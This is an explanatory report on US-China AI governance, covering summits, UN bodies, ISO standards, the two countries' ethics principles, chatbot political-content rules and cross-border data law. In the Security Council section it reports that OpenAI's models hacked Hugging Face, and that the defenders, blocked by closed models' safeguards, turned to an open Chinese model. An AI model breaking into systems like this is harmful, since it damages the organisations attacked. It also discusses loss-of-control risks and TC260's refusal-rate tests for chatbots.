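Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China.

| Text | United States | China | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Serious risks from frontier models |
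| UN resolution, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Wider access and trustworthy AI |

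None of these texts creates a legal duty, and governments' decisions to sign have depended on politics at least as much as on content. At Seoul, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, which did not include China, made a separate leaders' declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The Trump administration, then a month old, refused to sign in Paris, where Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. A year later it signed in New Delhi. The declaration there was voluntary, so the administration could sign it even though the head of its delegation told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

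The most specific promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit, China's Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in promising to define which risks from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These promises are also voluntary, and each company sets its own limit.

The two UN resolutions show that each government will support the other's wording when little is at stake. Both resolutions exclude military AI, the main subject of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

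In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise the evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments. Neither body obliges countries to change their policies. The United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's membership in February 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in summer 2026 for the dialogue's first session, by which time the panel had produced its first report.

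The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI standards, SC 42, in which each member country's standards body has one vote. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and an American body runs its secretariat. It published a shared AI vocabulary in 2022. In 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage AI, which China has adopted as a national standard.

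Work on international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 may be the most routine AI cooperation between the United States and China. Its effect on safety is modest, because an auditor who applies ISO/IEC 42001 checks a company's procedures and doesn't test whether its model can help make a pathogen. Companies can also ignore the standard unless a law or contract requires it.

### Forums that include only one of them

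The International Network of AI Safety Institutes connects government testers from the United States and its partners. It grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which ten governments and the European Union promised to develop a common scientific understanding of AI safety. The network began work in November 2024 with institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members share expertise and have run tests together, but the network cannot give orders to governments or companies. In late 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name, as the United States had already done with its own institute.

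Because China is absent, the people best placed to compare testing methods do so without Chinese colleagues. There are a few indirect links. For example, Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's institute, signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice alongside the heads of Chinese laboratories.

China has meanwhile built an organisation without the United States. *Special Edition*, by aisafetychina, reports that China proposed a global body for AI cooperation at its Shanghai conference in July 2025, when the details were still vague. A year later, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes its approach as multilateral, with a "Global South vision". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) found no major Western democracy among the members and says China pitched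 the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI. The prospect of shared AI gives poorer countries a good reason to join, but it offers little to those who want common tests of dangerous models.

Chinese officials have supported an international AI institution within the UN framework since October 2023. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects such statements and treats them as encouraging. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for willing partners. The statements are evidence that Beijing likes the idea of an international body, but not that it would let foreign inspectors test a Chinese model.

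### The Security Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day Xi arrived in Washington, executives from three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. Bengio, who co-chairs the new UN panel, also spoke and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly discovered threats.

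Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that countries begin with narrow agreements all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to evaluate models and verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Verification is the hard part because a government would have to let outsiders learn something about its best models.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disagreed with the other executives about the main danger. He told the Council that the bigger risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his staff tried to use closed American models in their defence, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. The hack came close to crossing the fourth Beijing red line, although that line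 applies only if the harm is serious.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared global governance. Trump had told the General Assembly that week that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, said that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology, which Roytburg reads as criticism of American chip controls. Accounts of the session describe briefings and speeches but no resolution.

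### Did any of this reach the governments?

The 2024 nuclear statement is the best example of an unofficial forum's contribution. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had publicly agreed on human control seven months before Biden and Xi endorsed it. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden and had contacts in government. At the 2025 event, Kahl said the teams were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not quite say that the teams had caused the endorsement.

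The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop", so American officials didn't need Brookings to give them the idea. The dialogue may have shown them that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the idea in a shared text. That would be a real contribution, but the only public evidence for it is the order of events and participants' accounts.

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped found the IDAIS dialogues, says that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements in making policy. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) adds that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the red lines. Both pages come from FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the statements. Zhang may well be right, since China's 2025 risk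 catalogue discusses loss of human control at length, but a Chinese policy document that cited the statements would be much better evidence.

Unofficial groups also proposed something like the incident channel before the governments did. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting in 2024, and Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents shortly before the May 2026 summit. But the idea of a hotline between rivals is old (Washington and Moscow agreed on one in 1963), and no public record shows where Bessent's team got it. The Security Council session can't have been the source, because Bessent made the proposal three days before it.

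Several things may have contributed to Trump and Xi's decision in May to restart official talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that participants in a separate unofficial dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025 discussed closer contact between the governments and drew up recommendations for both. Chinese scholars also argued publicly for official talks. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos would probably have been enough on its own. Chinese commentators in Asia Times (2026) say Washington wanted September's talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July, but those partnerships came too late to explain the decision itself.

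The clearest example of a forum's influence is the international network of AI safety institutes, which China could not join. By Sheehan's account, China set up CnAISDA after foreign contacts told Chinese experts what joining the network would require. The prospect of membership changed how China organised its safety work, at least formally.

Sceptics object that these forums mostly gather people who already agree, and the signature lists support that objection. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang recur throughout the IDAIS lists, and Fu Ying, who helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. When another group called for AI red lines in September 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* found that many of its signatories had also signed the earlier Beijing statement. Because the groups overlap, their five statements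 are not independent signs of agreement between the two countries.

The objection applies less to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, where participants disagree. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying of the Chinese team said that the current technical path would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas. Xiao replied that Chinese experts were fiercely divided on this. By June 2026, Lu was describing such AI as an issue "of paramount strategic importance", though he did not predict when anyone would build it. The dialogue may not have changed his emphasis, but it gave the Americans a chance to hear the debate within China.

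Some unofficial visitors also seek out people they have yet to persuade. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China about two weeks before the May summit, when they made the American case about loss of control and listened to the response.

Including people closer to the work would help, but IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that unofficial talks could expose what a country's systems can do, which governments may have security reasons to keep secret. A professor can discuss loss of control in general terms more safely than an engineer who has just tested a new model. Unofficial groups also cannot authorise anything, even if their members are well chosen. Kyle Chan of Brookings told an audience in October 2026 that official talks matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical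 ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

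## Do the two governments share ethical standards for AI?

In June 2019, the United States and China accepted the same five ethical principles for AI. Trump and Xi were both at the Osaka summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, where the leaders welcomed the principles. Under these principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The principles are not binding. The G20 took them from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies to which China does not belong.

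China thereby accepted a text that asks developers to respect human rights and "democratic values". Beijing conceded little, because the Communist Party counts democracy among its official values and decides what the word means. With much of the ethical vocabulary that the two governments share, disagreement likewise appears only when somebody has to apply a word to a model.

### What each government has endorsed

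China's main statement of AI ethics is a set of norms that an expert committee under the science ministry published in September 2021. The committee listed six basic duties, nearly all of which an American company could endorse: improve human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, hold people accountable, and teach them about ethics.

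Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 addresses similar topics and adds foreign policy. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, that governments should respect one another's sovereignty, and that nobody should form exclusive groups to hold other countries back. Premier Li Qiang presented a longer Action Plan in July 2025 that combines the same elements. China therefore treats access to technology as a question of fairness, while the United States treats its chip controls as a matter of security.

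The AI Safety Governance Framework, China's official catalogue of AI risks, is more technical than the country's diplomatic texts. The standards committee TC260 wrote the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), to carry out Xi's initiative. Version 2.0, from September 2025, classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Leading labs and universities contributed to the framework, as did Alibaba and Huawei (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so it is probably a better guide to Chinese expert opinion than any diplomatic text.

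*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the framework's first version as non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the annual updates as a way for the internet regulator, the CAC, to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws. In May 2026, the same standards committee published ethics guidelines for companies that use AI. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) points out that these do not create new rules either.

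The nearest American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for companies. NIST wanted AI systems to be reliable, safe, secure, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, "with harmful bias managed". This list differs from the Chinese one mainly in style.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, three days before China's plan, is mainly about winning the AI race. It includes research on AI control and tests for cyber and biological dangers, but it also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI risk framework. The plan says that international bodies have promoted codes of conduct at odds with American values and have let Chinese companies shape standards for surveillance. It calls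 on American officials to counter China's influence in those bodies, which would make it harder for the two governments to write common standards.

Federal policy has since relied mostly on the companies to police themselves. The accord that Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026 provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

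### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) systematically compared the two countries' texts in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read 44 documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They gathered these in April 2024, taking the government texts from the tracker Digital Policy Alert and a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. They added technical reports and policy papers from companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its domestic audience. They also excluded court rulings, think-tank reports and local rules such as California's.

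The researchers read each document line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they concerned, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University archive. Two of them separately judged how much the countries agreed on each subject, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material suggested similar understandings, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it suggested different understandings.

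| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Weak robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

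The two governments agree on a lot for rivals, though some of that agreement has little substance. For example, one of the strong overlaps in governance is that officials and companies should consult people. The governments agree more about the risks than about how to address them. The weak result on privacy may be partly due to the choice of documents, since the study did not cover China's Personal Information Protection Law.

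A bigger problem is that the two sets of documents come from different kinds of sources. About 85% of the American passages come from the federal executive, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI supplies much of the evidence. Nearly half of the Chinese passages come from companies. An apparent agreement between the United States and China is therefore sometimes an agreement between an American president and a company such as Alibaba. The researchers also tagged the passages using their own judgement and did not calculate how consistently different people would have tagged the same passage.

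Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, after the researchers had finished their analysis. If they repeated it today, they would probably find more overlap on loss of control, which few Chinese documents discussed in 2024, and less on bias, which the Trump administration sees very differently.

Comparing texts cannot show whether anyone enforces a rule, or whether the officials who wrote it meant it. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may miss how policy works in practice. They add that the subjects two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

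### Fairness, transparency and human control

**Fairness.** The 2021 Chinese norms state that all of society should share the benefits of AI, and that developers should avoid bias and offer alternatives to vulnerable people who cannot easily use an AI service. Xi's initiative extends the idea from people to countries. A Chinese diplomat who talks about fairness in AI may therefore mean that Nigeria should have good models or that Huawei should be able to buy good chips.

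NIST used "fairness" mainly to refer to bias and discrimination against people, and warned that ideas of fairness differ between cultures. American presidents have also differed on it. Biden's order directed agencies to prevent AI from worsening discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing. In December 2025 Trump signed an order criticising Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false answers. On paper, at least, the American position on bias in 2023 was closer to the Chinese norms than to the American position in 2026.

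Baichuan, a Chinese developer that tests its models for bias, has acknowledged that its tests may not fully account for biases that matter outside China. American tests may likewise miss biases that matter in China. In practice, the two countries could share a method for measuring bias and still need different test questions.

Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between the two governments on **transparency**. NIST defined it as the extent to which people who use an AI system can get information about the system and its outputs. Similarly, Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to tell users how they choose content. But the study found only weak overlap on information disclosure, which is how a company would provide transparency. The governments agree that people should know more, but they don't agree on who must disclose which information.

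The Chinese norms also pair transparency with a demand that others be able to audit, supervise and trace AI systems. In China the state is usually the supervisor, and disclosure laws reflect that.

The two governments are closest in what they mean by **human control**. Under China's 2021 norms, people may refuse an AI service, leave it whenever they like and shut a system down at any time, so that AI always stays under human control. Xi used almost the same phrase at the White House in September 2026. Roytburg thought it echoed what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, but the phrase had been in Chinese policy for five years.

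*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" from the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed. The American Action Plan treats control mainly as a research problem. It recommends work on understanding and controlling advanced models, partly because the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour it cannot predict.

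The principle leaves open whether human control should belong to the user, the company or the government. Chinese officials also use "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) in a slogan about technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Engineers from either country would still recognise the basic requirement that somebody must be able to stop the machine, which is a more definite basis for agreement than fairness.

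### Socialist values and "woke AI"

Both governments have rules about the politics of chatbots. In July 2023 the CAC and six other Chinese agencies issued measures on generative AI that require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also forbid discrimination and obscenity.

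Chinese companies have to test which questions their models refuse. A 2024 standard from TC260 called for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and required it to refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Developers could meet that requirement by making models refuse anything sensitive, so the standard also called for at least 500 questions that a model should answer, some of them about China's political system and history, and allowed it to refuse no more than 5% of those sampled. To pass, a model has to discuss Chinese politics in an acceptable way, which is harder than avoiding the subject.

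The American rule is an order Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A company can comply partly by disclosing the instructions it gives its model.

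Both the US and Chinese governments have decided that a model's political leanings are a government concern, described what they want in broad terms, and left companies to guess how officials will apply those terms. The American order is also less neutral than the name of its principle suggests, since it calls DEI an ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right. A company that wanted federal contracts might reasonably make its model a little more agreeable to the president than the text requires.

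But the parallel breaks down over what happens to a company that disagrees:

- The American order covers models that federal agencies buy, while the Chinese measures cover any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China.
- An American company that fails may lose a contract but can go on selling its chatbot to everyone else. A Chinese company may be unable to release its product.
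- The American order forbids favouring an ideology, at least in principle. The Chinese measures require companies to uphold one.
- An American company can challenge the government in court under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A Chinese developer has no comparable way to contest the party's values.

The difference in scope could shrink. If federal contracts became so valuable that every major developer offered only one model, built to meet the procurement rule, the rule would affect ordinary users too. Developers could still legally offer those users a different model.

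Each government also tests for what the other's rules encourage. The Action Plan calls for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models in its comparison. Refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings is the safe answer in China, but it would look like censorship to CAISI. The two countries' testers could hardly agree on how to score political answers, but they could leave those questions out, since they aren't needed to test whether a model can help make a pathogen.

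### Do the leaders want common rules?

Trump has fairly consistently opposed international regulation of AI, but he has been much less consistent about safeguards. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. Two days after the speech, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, in a post quoted in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Prosecutors can punish a company or a criminal after some kinds of harm, but they do not test models before release.

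Trump has also objected to working with Xi in particular, saying at the launch of a government website that he did not want to govern AI with him because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

In November Trump sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards as long as the rules did not leave America in "a deep second position" to China, where he claimed companies faced no such limits.

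Trump was wrong about China, where companies must register and test many models before the public can use them. He was partly right, because Chinese rules restrict what a model may tell people much more than how capable it may become. But if he would accept rules only if China has them too, that is an argument for a common rule, and he hasn't drawn that conclusion.

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). He discussed "minimal" guardrails with Xi that day but never defined them. They would have to be consistent with that position. Voluntary testing and the incident channel would be, but a treaty that limited American developers almost certainly wouldn't.

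Xi sounds much keener than Trump on working together on AI safety. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account of the September summit, Xi told Trump the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again called on both countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. These statements are at odds with Trump's claim that China shared his wish to leave AI exactly where it was.

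Xi also has less to lose by calling for global AI rules. American companies have the strongest models, so a common limit on the most capable systems would probably bind them first. China already regulates its own companies, and a call for global rules appeals to the developing countries it is courting. Xi also wants AI to grow faster. At the Shenzhen gathering, according to IANS, he urged countries to adopt AI more widely and improve the flow of data across borders. His concern about control may still be sincere, but his speeches are weak evidence of what he would give up.

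In these remarks, neither president named a limit he would accept on his own country's developers. Xi seems to want common rules in general, and Trump seems willing to consider a few small ones if they don't slow American companies down.

### Can they agree on rules without agreeing on values?

One hopeful view is that the two governments don't need to agree on values. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for an arrangement that people with different moral or religious beliefs can all support, each for their own reasons. In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China applied the idea to AI ethics, arguing that people from different cultures can often agree on practical steps even when they would justify them differently. For example, the same laboratory test would suit a Chinese party official who wants a model kept away from pathogen designs to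 preserve social stability and an American official who wants this to protect individual lives.

Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus, in which everyone has moral reasons to keep the arrangement even if their power grows, from a truce that lasts only while it suits both sides. Any US-China agreement on AI would look more like the truce. If one country gained a large lead, it might see little reason to keep sharing its knowledge. That is a good argument against relying on such an agreement for decades, but a weaker argument against making one, since rivals have often kept useful truces for years and the US and China have not yet reached even a modest one on testing.

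A more pessimistic view is that shared wording does harm by hiding the conflict. Delegations that sign a sentence about "safe and fair AI" may accuse each other of cheating a year later. This danger exists even on subjects where they seem to agree. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state think tank's safety benchmark had put hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model produces forbidden text. American evaluators also want to know whether the model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search would. Both countries could report that they had tested for chemical risks, even though a model might pass one test and fail the other.

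But this is mainly a reason to draft agreements carefully. Instead of using "fair" and "safe", the two sides could specify which questions to ask a model, what help it may have and what result counts as a failure. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary is useful for the same reason. Vague words can help early on by letting officials start meeting before they have settled everything, as may have happened with the September agreement on "incidents". But they become dangerous once somebody has to use the channel.

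Others would start with narrow prohibitions, as Amodei suggested to the Security Council. Most of the Beijing red lines follow similar reasoning. For example, no faction in either capital wants terrorists to have engineered viruses, so negotiators could skip the argument about socialism and democracy. They would also have a legal precedent, since both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention.

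The precedent also shows the weakness of this approach. The convention already bans the weapons, however people make them, and it has no inspection system. A terrorist who ignores it would also ignore a ban on using AI to make them. To make a difference, the two governments would have to require developers to take steps such as testing each new model for this kind of help and withholding it if it gives too much. They would then need to agree on a test, a threshold and a way to check the results, so the prohibition would no longer be narrow.

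Chinese texts have been inconsistent even on the basic commitment. Siddiqui and colleagues note that one 2024 draft of a TC260 standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and that a later draft dropped it. The 2025 framework covers the risk. A narrow ban still seems the best place to start, because testers from both countries can work on a definite question without first having to defend their government's idea of fairness.

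## How do the rules on data limit what can be shared?

If American and Chinese testers agreed on a question to put to every new model, they would want to compare the results, and after a real incident they would also want to see the evidence. Data law barely restricts much of this material, such as test questions, scores, the steps of a method and written accounts of what failed, because it contains no information about identifiable people. Records from real use are harder to share, because an AI agent that breaks into a hospital or a bank leaves a log full of other people's diagnoses and account details.

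China regulates personal and security-related data leaving the country, whatever its destination. The United States has few general controls on sending data abroad, but it restricts certain deals with China and five other countries. A Chinese lab that wants to share data therefore mostly faces paperwork and uncertainty, while an American lab is largely free to share it outside a short list of forbidden deals.

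### China: a reason to hold the data, then a route out

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company needs a legal ground for anything it does with personal information. The usual ground is consent, but others include a contract with the person, staff management, a legal duty, an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or property, and reasonable use of information that is already public. The law has no equivalent of Europe's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company weigh its own purpose against the harm to the person, so a lab can't use a stranger's medical record merely because its research is worthwhile.

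Health records, financial accounts, biometric data, a person's movements and anything about a child under 14 count as sensitive. A company must have a specific purpose and a real need to handle this data, and if it relies on consent, it must ask for it separately.

The Data Security Law, also from 2021, sorts all data by the damage a leak could do to the country. It most tightly controls "core data", which bears on national security and vital parts of the economy. The next tier is "important data", whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public order. Everything else is "general data". A file can be important data even if it contains no personal information, which matters a lot for records of cyberattacks.

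Companies often cannot tell whether they hold "important data". The Cyberspace Administration of China's current export rules, the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), require companies to identify and declare their important data, but also say that they need not apply for review of data that no authority has notified them is important or publicly designated as such. In *Moving Data, Moving Target*, a Stanford analysis, Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024) point out that a company could read this as permission to relax or as a warning that the responsibility is its own. They doubt that the ambiguity is a mistake, since a regulation that took effect in January 2025 repeats it.

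A company that wants to send personal information abroad has three possible routes:

- **Security assessment:** the CAC reviews the transfer beforehand, and an approval lasts three years.
- **Standard contract:** the company and the foreign recipient sign a text that the CAC wrote, and the company files it with local officials.
- **Certification:** an accredited body checks how the company and the recipient protect the data. Detailed rules for this route took effect in January 2026.

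The 2024 rules choose between them by counting the people whose information the company has exported since 1 January of the same year.

| Exported since 1 January | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
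| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Any important data | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, need an assessment for any personal information, unless an exemption applies.

The exemptions cover everyday business, such as booking a flight or managing foreign staff, and emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or property. They also cover academic cooperation data that contains no personal information or important data. Exempt transfers do not count towards the thresholds, according to the law firm Fangda's *China promulgated the Provisions on Standardizing and Promoting Cross Border Data Flows* (2024). Companies making exempt transfers must still inform people and assess the effect on them.

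These rules are looser than they used to be. Until 2024, a company needed an assessment for ordinary information on 100,000 people, and the count could cover almost two years. Free-trade zones can relax the rules further by publishing "negative lists" of the data that still needs one of the three routes. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai expanded its list this spring. But how much a company gains depends on its industry and data, according to China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026).

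Enforcement has become stricter. In July 2026 Shanghai's regulator announced a fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) on the travel company Ctrip for exporting personal information without the required assessment. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the largest penalty so far under the export rules, and gives the same assessment thresholds as the 2024 text. The maximum for serious violations is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The regulator did not explain what Ctrip had sent or to whom, so other companies can't learn much from the case. In September the CAC published another batch of cases, including one about a computer application that sent personal information abroad (HexCode, *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, 2026). China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026) describes draft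 rules from August that would make the largest data handlers register and set up an oversight committee.

Both 2021 laws also forbid anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. The ban covers data of every kind and in any amount. The Chinese term for law enforcement (执法, *zhifa*) also covers regulators that enforce administrative rules, so a cautious lawyer would also worry about giving data to foreign regulators.

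### The United States: who is buying?

American law, by contrast, allows a company to collect, use and send personal data unless some law forbids it. Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Federal statutes instead cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records held by hospitals and insurers, bank customers' details, and children's data online. The Federal Trade Commission can also punish a company that breaks its privacy promises.

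About 20 states have filled part of the gap with general privacy laws, beginning with California in 2018. They typically let people see and delete their data and refuse its sale, but they create nothing like China's security assessment.

The most important federal restrictions come from national security policy. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from selling or otherwise providing sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The ban applies however few people the data covers. But it applies only to firms that trade in data they did not collect from the people concerned, so most AI labs fall outside it.

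The Justice Department then wrote a much broader rule, 28 CFR Part 202, which took effect in April 2025. Its text appears in the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It protects bulk sensitive personal data, meaning sensitive data on more than a set number of Americans over the previous 12 months:

- 100 people for human genomic data, and 1,000 for some related biological data;
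- 1,000 people for biometric identifiers, or 1,000 devices for precise location;
- 10,000 people for health data, and the same number for financial data;
- 100,000 people for linked identifiers, such as a username paired with an email address.

If a file mixes categories of data, the lowest threshold among those categories applies. Names paired only with email or postal addresses don't count, however long the list. The rule also protects any amount of data on certain government sites and personnel.

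Sharing a large dataset breaks the rule only if it involves a particular kind of deal. The rule prohibits data brokerage with China, meaning selling data, licensing access to it, or similar commercial transactions. It also prohibits covered deals that would give a Chinese recipient bulk genomic or related biological data. It restricts agreements with vendors, employees and investors. For example, an American company may hire a Chinese contractor whose work involves bulk data only if it follows federal security requirements designed to stop the contractor from reading the data in usable form.

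Whether it is legal to send data to a country of concern can depend on whether somebody pays for it. In a Justice Department example, an American researcher swaps bulk genetic data with a colleague in such a country while the two write a journal article. The department does not treat this as data brokerage because no money or other benefit changes hands. If a university in that country gives the American a grant on condition of receiving the data, the transfer becomes brokerage and the rule prohibits it.

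The exemptions include banking, telephone service, personal messages, and published or other expressive material. The University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions* warns researchers that the exemption for expressive material generally does not cover technical or functional data. A published paper on AI safety would be exempt, but the raw data behind it might not be.

The most useful exemption for cooperation between governments covers the official business of the United States government. It applies to federal employees, contractors and grantees, and to work under an agreement with the government. A related exemption covers data that the government shares under international agreements, including the US-China science and technology agreement of 1979. But when the two countries renewed that agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging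 technologies.

The rule was still in the federal code in mid-July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page lists only one amendment among its current documents, a correction from April 2025.

### Training data

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to get training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Developers must also work to make the data more accurate and diverse. Under the 2024 TC260 standard that set the refusal tests for chatbots, developers should not use a source if a sample shows that more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. "Harmful" includes political content, so a foreign news archive could fail even if it is accurate.

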